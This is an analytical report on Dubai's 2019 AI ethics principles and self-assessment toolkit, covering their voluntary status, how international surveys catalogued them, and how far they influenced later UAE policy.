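# How Dubai's AI Ethics Principles Were Received and Criticised Internationally

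## What the Dubai principles say and what force they have

The Dubai principles are a set of voluntary commitments on the ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI). Dubai, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), runs its own digital policy alongside the federal government's. Its department for digital services, the Smart Dubai Office, which had become Digital Dubai by 2021, wrote the principles and published them in January 2019 as part of its Ethical AI Toolkit. The toolkit also contains a longer set of guidelines and a questionnaire that organisations can use to score their own AI systems. Within months, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) included the principles in their worldwide survey of ethics guidelines.

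### The launch and its aim

Smart Dubai announced the toolkit on 8 January 2019. In that day's release, Smart Dubai (2019) said that each company handled ethical questions in its own way, and that firms might hold back research because they could not predict what governments would do next. It argued that common guidance would ease both problems and build public trust, since people could see companies following advice that anyone could read online.

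From the first day, the office presented the toolkit as guidance that comes before law. Its director general, Aisha bint Butti bin Bishr, said governments, non-governmental organisations and companies agreed that AI needed regulation, but the field was "not yet mature enough to devise fixed rules to govern it". She said organisations still wanted direction, and regulators had to start learning how to oversee the technology without stifling innovation.

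To write the document, Smart Dubai ran what it called a benchmarking exercise and then consulted other organisations. The release lists the telecommunications regulator, the health authority, the Roads and Transport Authority, the electricity and water utility and several other government bodies. The companies were Microsoft, IBM, Google, the telecoms operator Etisalat and the accountancy firm PwC. These organisations build, buy or supervise AI systems, and the release lists no group that represents the people those systems affect.

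Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics*, the office's web page for the document, gives the eventual goal as "widespread agreement and adoption of commonly-agreed policies" on ethical AI, "not just in Dubai but around the world". This is a hope that the world will agree on shared policies, with Dubai's text as a first draft that others help to improve. The office also made its self-assessment tool easy to copy by releasing it under a Creative Commons licence, which lets any government or company share and adapt it, even commercially, provided they credit the owner.

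### Four headings, twelve commitments

The principles fit on a single page and are grouped under four headings: Ethics, Security, Humanity and Inclusiveness. *Case study of the U4SSC Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* (Song, 2023) lists twelve commitments under these headings. Yiwei Song worked for the Dubai Digital Authority and wrote the case study for a United Nations initiative on smart cities, so it is a good source for the wording but not an impartial one on whether the principles have succeeded.

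Under Ethics, the commitments are to make AI systems "fair", "accountable", "transparent" and "as explainable as technically possible". Only the last has a stated limit, so an operator can use a system whose outputs no one can explain with current technology and still meet that commitment.

The Security heading has two commitments. AI systems will be "safe, secure, and controllable by humans", and they should not be able to "autonomously hurt, destroy or deceive humans". The word "autonomously" limits the second commitment to harm that a system does by itself, so it doesn't cover a person who uses a well-controlled system to hurt or deceive somebody.

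Humanity is the most general of the four principles. Under it, AI systems should have human values and benefit society, and there should be a plan for a future in which they grow more intelligent.

Inclusiveness covers several different aims. The governance of AI should be "a global effort", and society as a whole should share in the benefits. AI systems should also "promote human values, freedom, and dignity" and "respect people's privacy".

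These final two lines are the closest the principles come to a promise about people's rights. None of the twelve commitments contains the word "rights" or refers to a treaty, constitution or statute against which someone could measure "freedom" or "dignity". Under the principles, AI systems should respect privacy, but no commitment mentions a ministry, police force or company that must behave in a certain way.

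The document includes privacy, but not as a headline principle. Smart Dubai wrote the detailed guidelines to expand only the Ethics heading, and they cover fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. They have no separate section on privacy, security, freedom or dignity. The lack of a privacy section is a little surprising, because a Smart Dubai adviser made the case for the principles in Apolitical's *AI ethics and Dubai* by pointing to Sidewalk Toronto, a Canadian urban development that had raised public concern over data privacy.

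### How the self-assessment tool works

Organisations can apply the guidelines through a questionnaire, Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool*, which is meant for both "AI developer organisations" and "AI operator organisations". The UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022), a later federal guide that drew on Dubai's, illustrates the difference with a company that builds a facial recognition system (the developer) and sells it to a border force (the operator). Either can fill in the questionnaire, and Smart Dubai recommends starting it at the idea stage and returning to it through to maintenance.

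The user first describes the system and classifies its decisions as non-significant, significant or critical. The class determines which guidelines apply. The federal guide treats a company's decision to make an employee redundant as significant, and a criminal verdict that carries a life sentence as critical.

The four parts that follow each cover one topic under Ethics. For each guideline, the user rates their own organisation's performance as full, partial, none or not applicable, and must explain any "not applicable" answer. The user also ticks the mitigation measures the organisation has taken, or writes in others, and answers some questions.

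Guidelines worded with "should" are highly recommended, while those worded with "should consider" are moderately recommended and count for less in the score. Under the federal guide, for example, operators whose systems inform significant decisions should give the people affected a way to challenge those decisions, but should only consider doing so for non-significant ones.

The arithmetic is simple. Smart Dubai awards 1 point for full performance, 0.7 for partial, and 0 for none or not applicable. It multiplies each result by the weight of the guideline, adds the products up, and divides by the total that full marks would have earned:

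ethical performance level = sum of (weight × points) ÷ sum of weights

A score above 70% is "decent", one from 50% to 70% is moderate, and a lower one means that the organisation should do more before it takes the project forward. Suppose that highly recommended guidelines have a weight of 2 and others have a weight of 1, and that two of each apply to a system. Its operator reports fully meeting one highly recommended guideline and partly meeting the other, and fully meeting one of the remaining guidelines and not meeting the other at all. The total is 2 + 1.4 + 1 + 0 = 4.4 out of a possible 6, or 73%, so the system rates as decent even though its operator ignored one guideline and only partly met a highly recommended one.

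Partial performance earns such a generous mark that an organisation answering "partial" to everything scores exactly 70%, whatever the weights are, and changing one answer to "full" lifts it into the top band. The results page offers some protection against this sort of averaging by displaying a red alert box for each highly recommended guideline that applies to the system and for which the organisation has taken no measures. Smart Dubai also warns that a score of 100% "does NOT mean a system is fully ethical", only that the organisation has met the minimum set of guidelines for that class of decision.

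The tool relies entirely on the organisation's own assessment. The user picks the class of decision, judges the performance and reads the result. Smart Dubai said the tool "will not be audited, checked or regulated during this time". The office planned to use the data to track how widely organisations adopted the toolkit, and perhaps eventually to let them compare scores. The instructions include no step for an outsider to review the answers or for the organisation to publish them. This is hard to reconcile with the launch argument about trust, which depended on the public being able to see who was following the advice.

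### Intended users and the advisory board

Smart Dubai intended the toolkit for three groups: government entities that buy or build AI to provide services to the population; private firms, from start-ups to large enterprises, that supply AI to government or to their own customers; and individuals, meaning "anyone with an interest" in how ethical AI works in city services. The toolkit gives individuals much less to do. A resident can read it and send comments through a feedback form, but Smart Dubai described no route for complaining about a particular system.

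The launch release had also promised a board of experts to review the guidelines, and the AI Ethics Advisory Board first met in March 2019. Younus Al Nasser, the assistant director general of Smart Dubai, chaired it. The other public-sector members that Smart Dubai (2019) named came from Smart Dubai itself, the electricity and water utility, the emirate's cyber-security centre, a school of government and Dubai Police, which sent the director of its AI department. IBM, Microsoft, Google and the law firm Eversheds Sutherland each had a seat, as did Cyrus Hodes, a member of an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Three of the four companies had already advised on the draft. As with the consultation, the list includes no civil liberties or consumer organisation.

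The board's role was to advise on the practical application of AI ethics in Dubai and on the path from "soft regulation" to responsible innovation. Smart Dubai planned three board meetings for 2019. Song's case study describes a stronger role, calling the board a robust governance mechanism that oversees the deployment of ethical AI. But the same study describes compliance with the principles as "decentralized", which in practice means that each organisation is responsible for its own compliance. Okan Geray, who reviewed the study, was a Smart Dubai adviser and sat on the board. The founding release is the better guide to the board's powers, and it gives the board no authority to inspect a system, hear a complaint or stop a project.

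### A voluntary document

Lawyers and political scientists use the term soft law for published norms that guide conduct but carry no legal duty or penalty. The Dubai principles are soft law, since Smart Dubai, which issued them, describes the guidelines in the tool as "recommended instead of compulsory". In *Dubai's unique approach to AI*, an interview with the technology magazine Express Computer, Al Nasser called the scheme a "voluntary approach" and believed that Dubai was the first city to set one out. Even the sternest sentence in the tool's instructions is only advice that Smart Dubai does "not suggest" going ahead with systems that score badly until they reach a certain level.

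Other bodies can give such a text more force than its issuer did. According to Song, Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority made the toolkit compulsory for all of its own AI systems. This binds the authority's staff, though the authority could presumably lift the requirement. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial law, regulates the processing of personal data by autonomous systems under its Regulation 10. Mondaq's *AI regulation in the DIFC* says the rule covers the codes or principles on which a system relies, and that it lists guidelines from the Dubai Digital Authority as one example, alongside those of the OECD and UNESCO. The regulation is binding, but firms in the zone may rely on other guidelines instead of Dubai's.

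For everyone else the principles create no duty, and a breach has no legal consequence. Critics of voluntary codes cite this as a reason to doubt them. Bin Bishr argued at the launch that fixed rules would have come too early. That fairly described most of the world in January 2019, when few governments had any binding law written for AI. The argument is a weaker defence now that the text has remained voluntary for almost eight years.

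### What has happened to the document since

As of late 2026, there is no public sign that Digital Dubai has revised or withdrawn the principles. This is odd for a document meant to be improved continuously. Instead, the emirate and the federal government have published newer texts alongside it.

In 2021, Digital Dubai announced a training course for decision-makers and a goal of three trials in AI assurance in *An update on our next steps towards safe and fair AI*. The office borrowed the term "assurance" from accounting to refer to methods that help third parties trust that a system does what it should. It described the trials as "going further than our existing toolkit" and called audits integral to a growing digital economy. So by then the office had accepted, at least on paper, that self-assessment would not be enough.

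The federal guide of December 2022 is the closest thing to a second edition of Dubai's principles, though another government issued it. Its first four principles are Dubai's four Ethics commitments almost word for word. Four more follow, on robustness and security, human-centred AI, sustainability and privacy. Respect for people's privacy, which was the last sentence under Inclusiveness in Dubai's version, is now a principle with its own guidelines, and UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* later also listed data privacy separately. The guide recommends external audits for systems that make critical decisions, but it has the same legal status as Dubai's principles. It describes its guidelines as "non-binding", and the UAE AI Office's *What is the self-assessment tool for?* repeats Dubai's sentence about the absence of audits and checks.

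Within Dubai, the more important successor is probably the AI Policy for Government Entities, which officials announced in April 2025. *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (Government of Dubai Media Office, 2025) presents it as a single framework for governing AI across all government departments, based on explainability, human-centricity, interoperability and proactive regulation. The announcement does not mention the 2019 principles. A year later, Digital Dubai set up training for government staff that included a track for chief AI officers on putting "Dubai's AI policy and framework" into practice, according to *Digital Dubai launches AI to build an AI ready government workforce* (Government of Dubai Media Office).

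For government departments, the 2025 policy seems to have taken over much of the toolkit's role, while private firms still have the 2019 text and the federal text derived from it. Organisations do not always make clear which of these they mean. *Artificial Intelligence Management System Policy* (2024), from the emirate's arts agency, Dubai Culture, commits the agency to "the AI Ethics Guidelines" without naming their issuer. More guidance is likely to come from the federal level, because the UAE created an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority in June 2026. According to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*, its mandate includes setting standards and guidelines for the management of AI.

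## How global surveys counted and classified the document

By early 2020, researchers in Switzerland, the United States and Germany had each listed the Dubai principles among AI ethics documents. Because they made their lists for different purposes and sorted the documents differently, the Swiss team recorded the principles as guidance that the issuer had written for itself, while the German team recorded them as advice to others.

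### The Zurich survey

*Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich, examined whether the world was moving towards agreement on what ethical AI requires. The researchers had no existing database of guidelines, so they built one. They found 27 eligible documents through four web pages that collect links on AI ethics, 28 through Google searches, and 17 by following references in the documents they already had. They also watched for new releases until 23 April 2019 and added 12 by hand, bringing the total to 84.

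Smart Dubai's document is the only one of the 84 from the UAE, and it is one of the 12 late additions. The preprint's supplementary table labels it "Manual inclusion", as it does every document dated 28 November 2018 or later, including the well-known *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* from the European Commission's expert group. The main search had evidently ended before Smart Dubai launched its toolkit, so the label is not a sign that the document was obscure.

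Two other entries in Dubai's row are less reliable. Jobin and colleagues gave the date of publication as "n.a." and "2018?", although Dubai launched the principles on 8 January 2019 and their own reference list gives 2019. The error barely affects the survey, whose only finding about dates is that 88% of the documents came out after 2016, but it matters more for working out who published first. By the survey's own dates, Microsoft, IBM and Google had all published AI principles by June 2018, and all three then advised Smart Dubai on its draft.

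Jobin and colleagues classified the document's target audience as "self", a label they gave to 24 documents addressed to people within the issuer's own sphere of activity, such as a company's employees. But Smart Dubai (2019) announced the toolkit as advice for "individuals and organisations offering AI services", and its web page for the document also mentions industry and academia. The survey's category for documents aimed at several groups, which contains 27 documents, would have been a better fit.

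The survey's treatment of other governments weakens the argument that "self" fits because a city government's sphere includes everyone in the city. Jobin and colleagues put a discussion paper by Singapore's data protection commission in the category for several groups because it addressed businesses, trade associations and professional bodies. Smart Dubai's audience was at least as broad. A reader who relied on the table would think the document was a code for Smart Dubai's own staff and miss that the office also hoped to guide private firms.

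### Why the survey's privacy paragraph omits Dubai

The Zurich team compared the documents by coding them, which means tagging passages with categories so that they can be counted. One researcher tagged the relevant text in all 84 documents, producing 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped the codes into broader themes and arrived at eleven principles. For Dubai, the team coded both the short principles and the longer guidelines.

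The survey discusses the eleven principles one by one, with numbered references to the documents that make each point. Dubai's document is reference 34 in the preprint, and Jobin and colleagues cite it for five points. The table below lists those points beside the wording of Dubai's commitments. The table leaves out trust, sustainability and solidarity, which none of the twelve commitments names.

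| Principle in the survey | Documents, out of 84 | Closest wording in Dubai's commitments | Points for which the survey cites Dubai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | "transparent"; "as explainable as technically possible" | Human-AI interaction |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | "fair" | None |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | "safe, secure, and controllable by humans" | Mitigating risks |
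| Responsibility | 60 | "accountable" | None |
| Privacy | 47 | "respect people's privacy" | None |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | AI systems should benefit society | Human well-being; benefit to society; alignment with human values |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | "freedom" | None |
| Dignity | 13 | "dignity" | None |

The last column doesn't mean that the Zurich team found nothing in Dubai's document on fairness, accountability or privacy. The team must have found the first two, since the document has a set of detailed guidelines on each. The survey doesn't cite every document it counts under a theme. Its paragraph on privacy cites 31 different documents, but the team counted privacy in 47, so at least 16 were counted without being cited there.

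The citations support particular observations, such as that some documents treat privacy as a right or that others recommend collecting as little data as possible. A document that only commits to "respect people's privacy" gives a researcher little to cite. The missing reference is therefore weak evidence that Dubai's text doesn't mention privacy, but better evidence that it says nothing distinctive about it.

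It is less clear whether the survey counted Dubai's document under dignity. The survey lists only 13 of its 84 documents as mentioning dignity, and its paragraph on the principle cites 11 of them. Dubai's text contains the word, so it may be one of the other two, or the coders may have passed over it. The preprint doesn't resolve this because it has no table matching each document to its principles. The entries and reference numbers above are from the preprint, which was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019.

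### The Harvard sample

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2020), from Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, examined a much smaller set of 36 documents, chosen for their variety and prominence rather than as a full count. It sorted their contents under eight themes, such as privacy, accountability and human control of technology, each covering several narrower principles.

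Fjeld and colleagues correctly dated Dubai's document to January 2019. They coded it under privacy and, more lightly, under consent, one of the narrower principles within the privacy theme. The privacy coding is compatible with the Zurich survey, where the document could count towards the privacy total without being cited.

Nearly every document in the Harvard sample had a privacy code, so having one did little to distinguish Dubai's. The code shows that a document mentions privacy, not how much protection it offers. Fjeld and colleagues also found references to human rights in almost two-thirds of the documents, whereas Dubai's twelve commitments never use the word "rights".

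Being one of the 36 documents the Harvard team chose may be a greater compliment than being one of 84 found by a search meant to be exhaustive. But the team chose documents for variety as well as prominence, and a Gulf text would add variety to a sample full of American and European ones even if hardly anyone had read it. Inclusion therefore shows that the team knew of the Dubai principles and thought they belonged in a global comparison, but not that they were prominent.

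### AlgorithmWatch and the question of force

AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) sorted documents by whether anyone could enforce them, which neither academic team did. The German non-profit started the searchable list in 2019 and reorganised it in April 2020. Visitors to the site could submit missing guidelines, which AlgorithmWatch's staff classified. The inventory leaves out laws because they are binding by definition.

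AlgorithmWatch gave each document one of three labels:

- A "binding agreement" comes from an organisation that can penalise people for ignoring it, or that at least has a body, such as an ethics board, which hears complaints and can question decisions.
- A "voluntary commitment" is a set of clear rules that an organisation agrees to follow, with no stated consequence if it doesn't.
- A "recommendation" addresses other actors, or asks for measures that the issuer cannot carry out itself.

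AlgorithmWatch lists the Dubai principles under the United Arab Emirates, with the date 2019, the issuer type "government" and the label "Recommendation". The label fits the document well. Smart Dubai wrote mainly for other organisations, asked none of them to sign up, and ruled out audits and checks. The advisory board, which cannot hear complaints, does not make the document a binding agreement either. AlgorithmWatch's label contradicts the Zurich table, which gives the document's addressee as "self", and is the more accurate of the two on this point.

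Giving each document a single label hides some variation. The toolkit is compulsory within the Roads and Transport Authority, so the text is closer to a binding agreement there.

About two-thirds of the entries in the inventory are also labelled recommendations, including documents from the governments of Australia, Singapore and India. Only eight are binding agreements. AlgorithmWatch's own evaluation likewise found "only a few guidelines that indicate an oversight or enforcement mechanism". The criticism that Dubai published principles without enforcement therefore applies to most of the field in 2020.

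AlgorithmWatch's definition of binding guidelines names government institutions and professional associations as the typical issuers, because they can enforce compliance in ways that a campaign group or a panel of academics can't. One of the eight binding entries is the Canadian government's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, from 2019, the same year as Dubai's toolkit. Canada's scheme, like Dubai's, includes a questionnaire that scores an automated system, but federal departments have to complete it and publish the results. Smart Dubai chose to leave the use of its questionnaire to each organisation. The comparison suggests that a government could have gone further than Dubai did in 2019, at least with its own departments.

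The labels also need careful reading. Another of the eight binding entries is Google's external advisory council on AI, which the company dissolved in April 2019, little more than a week after announcing it. The inventory also contains a newspaper article. AlgorithmWatch warns that its categories are unsuitable for judging the "quality or accuracy of the ethical positions" in a document. The label on Dubai's entry describes only how the written rules are meant to secure compliance, and AlgorithmWatch did not visit organisations to see who followed them.

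The inventory's exact size is uncertain. The list itself gives a total of 167 guidelines, while the project's page gives 173, with no explanation for the difference. Some documents also appear twice. A French report on AI strategy is listed under both the strategy's name and that of the mission that wrote it, and a paper by the Internet Society, an American non-profit, also has two entries. These problems don't affect Dubai's entry, but they make precise percentages from the inventory less meaningful than they look.

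The list is also out of date, with no entry dated later than 2020. AlgorithmWatch ran it without dedicated funding, tried to get volunteers to maintain it, and stopped accepting submissions in April 2024. It omits the UAE's 2022 federal guide, which borrowed Dubai's wording, and every other set of guidelines that a government in the region has published since. The archived list still shows the Dubai principles as the UAE's only contribution, which was true when AlgorithmWatch compiled it but no longer is.

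### One entry for a whole region

Dubai's document stands out most in these collections for its origin. In the Zurich survey, the United States accounts for 20 documents and the United Kingdom for 14, together more than a third of the total. The European Union and its other member states account for 19. No country in Africa or South America has an entry of its own. The UAE has one, as do Canada, India, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Norway and Iceland.

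Jobin and colleagues saw this as a problem with the debate itself, in which richer countries had the larger say. They worried that local knowledge, cultural variety and fairness between regions would suffer. Their examples of underrepresented areas are Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia. They don't mention the Middle East, apparently because the survey included one document from the region, Dubai's.

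AlgorithmWatch's inventory shows the same imbalance, with Dubai's entry the only one from an Arab country or the Middle East. The imbalance persisted as collections grew. For *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão, Santos and colleagues (2023) gathered 200 documents, about two-thirds of them from North America and Western Europe.

Dubai's document was the only Arab entry partly because of how researchers searched. Jobin and colleagues in Zurich accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, the languages they could read, so a guideline published only in Arabic was ineligible. They acknowledged that language bias may have tilted their results towards English. Smart Dubai published its document on a public website in English as well as Arabic, with a title containing the exact words researchers were typing into Google. These were sensible choices for an office that wanted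 to be, in the words of the launch announcement, a "global technology standard-setter".

The surveys also attributed the city's document to the whole country. The Zurich team's world map shows the UAE among the countries with one guideline, and AlgorithmWatch also lists the text under the UAE. Smart Dubai answered to the government of one emirate, and in 2019 its principles did not represent the policy of Abu Dhabi or the federal ministries, but a reader of either list could easily take them for national policy. That reading became more reasonable in 2022, when the federal government adopted much of the text, though no one compiling a list in 2019 could have known this would happen.

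Another reason not to count each listing as a separate discovery is that the lists overlap a great deal. AlgorithmWatch and the Zurich team both include, for instance, a Japanese report with "Unofficial translation" in its title and a statement on radiology whose seven issuing societies appear in the same order. Either one list drew on the other or both drew on common sources. The entries for Dubai's document look more independent. The Zurich team called it "AI Principles & Ethics", after the web page, whereas AlgorithmWatch gives a longer title that mentions the "toolkit for implementation" and links to a PDF. Whoever submitted or wrote AlgorithmWatch's entry had probably gone to the document itself.

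Dubai's text is not a rarity in broader collections. The OECD's policy navigator, a database of AI initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, lists it under its Arabic title, *مبادئ وأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("principles and ethics of artificial intelligence"). The navigator covers strategies, laws, training schemes and laboratories as well as ethical guidelines. The UAE is well represented, and its other entries include the national AI strategy, the council that oversees AI in government departments, a Dubai programme that pairs technology companies with public bodies, and a national scheme to train 5,000 educators in using AI.

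These listings show that the Dubai principles existed, that researchers abroad could find them, and that for a time the main collections included no Arab counterpart. The compilers worked from published texts and didn't check whether anyone had built, changed or abandoned an AI system because of them, so the listings don't show whether the principles had any practical effect.

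## What evidence there is of influence

Smart Dubai wanted its principles to change how organisations in the city built AI and how governments elsewhere regulated it. There is better evidence that rule-makers copied the toolkit than that organisations used it or outsiders paid attention to it, but the only government known to have copied the text is the UAE's own.

### Use inside Dubai

Smart Dubai published its first figures after about a year, announcing on 2 February 2020 that the self-assessment tool had been applied to 18 "use cases", or specific uses of AI (Smart Dubai, 2020). Fifteen belonged to the Roads and Transport Authority. The other three, which Smart Dubai's AI Lab developed with partner agencies, were a system for detecting when emergency patients are getting worse, a school finder, and a risk engine for customs declarations.

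All 18 came either from the authority that had made the toolkit compulsory for its own systems or from the office that had written it. The announcement mentions no private companies, although they were among the toolkit's main intended users. The figures therefore don't show whether organisations would adopt the toolkit voluntarily.

The same announcement contains the best evidence that the tool affected anyone's work. Smart Dubai reported that the tool had helped the transport authority find "ethical gaps that had previously gone unnoticed", and that staff had learned more about transparency and accountability. This is plausible, since a team asked about appeals may well realise that it has never provided any. But Smart Dubai didn't describe any of the gaps or say whether the authority had closed them.

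Smart Dubai also counted 17,178 visits to the guidelines' web pages since the launch, or about 44 a day. One person may account for several visits, and some visits presumably came from government staff who had to consult the guidelines. The count is not broken down by country, so it does not measure interest abroad.

The electricity and water utility, DEWA, followed in November 2020. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) Adopts Smart Dubai's Ethical AI Toolkit* gives an average score of 89.95% across 13 projects. Most of these help manage equipment by forecasting electricity demand and solar output, inspecting solar panels, finding water leaks or controlling gas turbines. A few have more to do with people, such as the customer chatbot Rammas and a system for detecting tampering.

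The 89.95% average comes from DEWA's assessment of its own projects. Partial performance earns 0.7 of a point, so a project can reach that score by fully meeting guidelines that carry two-thirds of the total weight and only partly meeting the rest. The average could also hide a weak project. Twelve projects at 95% and a thirteenth at 29% would produce about the same average, though the thirteenth would be far below 50%, the score under which Smart Dubai recommends further work before a project goes ahead. DEWA published no individual scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the tampering detector, which could presumably cast suspicion on an innocent customer, scored as well as the solar forecasts.

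Besides filling in the questionnaire, DEWA based several internal policies and quality procedures on the toolkit and set a minimum score, below which a project needs closer inspection. The minimum score is a stricter control than anything Smart Dubai asked for. Dubai Media Office doesn't give the score or say whether any project fell below it.

Together, the two announcements cover 31 systems. For comparison, Song, the Digital Dubai employee who wrote the United Nations case study, says Dubai had seen "hundreds of AI use cases" before the launch. The two main users were also partly insiders, since both had advised on the draft and DEWA had a seat on the advisory board.

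There is little sign of growth after 2020. Song was working on the case study in April 2023, but its figures for assessments and web visits date from February 2020. Song still concludes that the principles have had a "significant" impact, with "widespread adoption". Song also describes the tool as a measure of "AI readiness" in data, technology and organisation, although its questions are about ethics. This is a surprising mistake from someone inside the office that runs the tool, and a reason to be cautious about the study's larger claims.

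No independent body has published a review of any of these assessments, and no public account names a project that an agency redesigned, delayed or abandoned because of one. Such cases may exist, since agencies rarely announce the projects they drop. But Smart Dubai had good reason to publicise one, and its closest example was the transport authority's mention of unspecified gaps.

### The federal government's copy

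Imitation is easier to establish because anyone can compare the texts. The federal AI ethics guide, dated December 2022, follows Dubai's document closely. The table compares wording from Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics* and its self-assessment tool with wording from the federal guide and the UAE AI Office's version of the tool.

| Passage | Dubai, 2019 | Federal government, 2022 and after |
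|---|---|---|
| Opening, on AI's potential | "incredibly exciting" | "incredibly exciting" |
| Opening, on a discussion of AI ethics | "urgently needed" | "needed" |
| Where agreed policies should eventually apply | "not just in Dubai but around the world" | "nationally and around the world" |
| What the tool scores a system against | "Dubai's AI Ethics Guidelines" | "the UAE's AI Ethics Principles and Guidelines" |
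| Whom users of the tool must credit | Digital Dubai Office | AI Office |

The federal drafters reused at least eight of Dubai's twelve commitments in the guide, not just the four under Ethics, and moved some of them. For example, the promises that AI systems will be controllable by humans and unable to "autonomously hurt, destroy or deceive" them are now guidelines under a principle on robustness. The drafters also seem to have kept one of Dubai's footnotes. For its definition of bias, the guide cites an online dictionary viewed on 4 October 2018, four years before the date on the guide but only three months before Dubai's launch.

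The most important addition is the separate principle on privacy. Under it, AI systems should use "the minimum intrusion necessary", and organisations should assess the effects on privacy and let people withdraw their consent where that applies. The principle also covers surveillance, which should not violate "internationally and/or UAE's accepted standards" of privacy, dignity and rights. The "and/or" leaves unclear whether meeting the national standard alone would be enough.

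Other additions deal with human rights and the environment, and for these the drafters seem to have used foreign sources. Their advice that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes" matches a line in the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, which are in the bibliography. The bibliography also includes texts from Microsoft, Google, Singapore and New York City, but not Dubai's document, so a reader of the guide could not tell where its basic structure came from.

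According to Song's case study, the UAE AI Office launched the guide "in collaboration with Dubai AI Lab" and "with reference to" Dubai's guidelines. Song's employer stood to gain from crediting Dubai, but the shared wording makes the claim easy to believe.

The strongest evidence of influence is that UAE federal officials based their guide on Dubai's text when they could have started from the European or OECD ones. This extended the text's reach from one emirate to seven. But the two governments are closely connected. Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, is also prime minister of the UAE, and Dubai's own AI Lab worked on the guide. If an unconnected government had chosen the text on its merits, that would be much better evidence of its quality.

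### The 2024 Charter and governments abroad

The UAE federal government's next major statement on AI ethics shows no visible sign of Dubai's influence. *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out twelve principles in five pages and doesn't mention the Dubai principles or reuse their distinctive phrases. The themes the two documents share are safety, bias, privacy, transparency, human oversight and accountability, which many AI ethics documents cover, so they aren't evidence of copying. Several of the charter's other principles, such as "technological excellence" and compliance with treaties and local laws, have no equivalent among Dubai's commitments.

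Some indirect influence is possible, since the AI Office published both the Charter and the 2022 guide. But officials now treat the Charter as the starting point. The UAE Government's *UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy* is presented as "an extension" of the Charter and has its own principles, including advancement and safety. Dubai's wording was most influential at the federal level in 2022, and later documents have moved away from it.

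No city or government outside the UAE is known to have cited the Dubai principles as its model. Smart Dubai's assistant director general, Younus Al Nasser, said in the February 2020 announcement that the guidelines should eventually become "a blueprint for governments" drafting AI laws. Three years later, Song wrote that they "can serve as a valuable reference for other cities", but named no city that had used them.

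In July 2025 the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Saudi Arabia, launched a self-assessment tool for AI ethics, which Arab News' *DCO launches new AI ethics tool to advance responsible technology use* (2025) described as "pioneering". Its purpose is similar to that of Dubai's tool, but this is weak evidence of influence, because nothing in the coverage connects the two and such tools were common by then. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) had already listed 16 tools for assessing algorithms, including Dubai's.

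The other lead is in that list, which contains a second "AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool", with the same name as Dubai's, and attributes it to a research series at the University of Colorado Law School. This could be an American adaptation, which the licence would allow. More probably it is a mistake in the table, with Dubai's title copied into the wrong row. Tidjon and Khomh give no details that would settle the question.

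### Who wrote about the toolkit

Much of the early commentary came from Smart Dubai itself. The day after the launch, the British trade site Think Digital Partners published Gary Flood's *Dubai issues formal guidance on what AI ethics should look like* (2019). Flood called the guidelines "intriguing", but the rest of the article mostly quotes and paraphrases the press release, with no outside opinion.

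*Artificial Intelligence: issues of ethics and morality* (2019), an unsigned article in the magazine Cities Today, is just as close to the official account. Its sentence about Dubai being the first city with such an approach reappears, barely altered, in the announcement of DEWA's scores, so both probably took it from Smart Dubai. The article also says that large technology companies and law firms, which it doesn't name, had reviewed the document and wanted to write it up in legal case studies.

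The most candid piece was by Andrew Collinge, a paid adviser to Smart Dubai, the office behind the toolkit. Writing for the policy platform Apolitical in early 2019, he presented the self-assessment tool as the feature that set Dubai apart from other issuers of principles. But he also made one of the most sceptical early comments on the toolkit. He raised the objection that ethical principles are too broad to mean much, and that governments would do better to train their staff in good judgement. "We do not necessarily disagree," he wrote, and he wondered whether anyone would still be "fixating on our own AI Ethics toolkit" in three years.

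The United Nations case study is Dubai's account of itself on a UN platform, so it can't count as an outside endorsement, even though it looks like a more impressive form of recognition. United for Smart Sustainable Cities, an initiative supported by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and other UN bodies, published it in Geneva, but Dubai's officials supplied almost everything in it. All five people listed as interviewees, including Al Nasser and Collinge, came, like Song, from the Dubai Digital Authority or its data arm. Another interviewee, Okan Geray, reviewed the study and chaired the UN initiative. According to the disclaimer, the opinions belong to the authors and may not represent those of the organisations involved.

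An earlier publication in the same programme, ITU's *Case study* of Smart Dubai's chatbot Rashid, also mentions the principles. It states that Rashid and other AI systems "are designed to abide by" them. It suggests that cities consider formulating and adopting their own ethics principles, but does not recommend Dubai's.

*Ethical urban AI in practice* (Galceran-Vercher and Vidal D'oleo, 2024), published by the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, includes Dubai among six case studies of "leading cities", along with Barcelona, Amsterdam, New York, San José and Singapore. This is the best evidence of outside recognition, because Dubai had no part in choosing the cities. However, the entry on Dubai is only a table of policies, and its description of the self-assessment tool repeats the official one almost word for word.

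San José's table in the same volume shows that the city requires a review of every AI purchase, publishes a register of its systems and takes comments from the public. Dubai's table has no entries for independent oversight, appeals or community engagement, and it doesn't mention the AI Ethics Advisory Board. Galceran-Vercher and Vidal D'oleo may have missed some things, such as DEWA's work on ethical procurement, which Song describes, but the board should have been easy to find if it was active in 2024.

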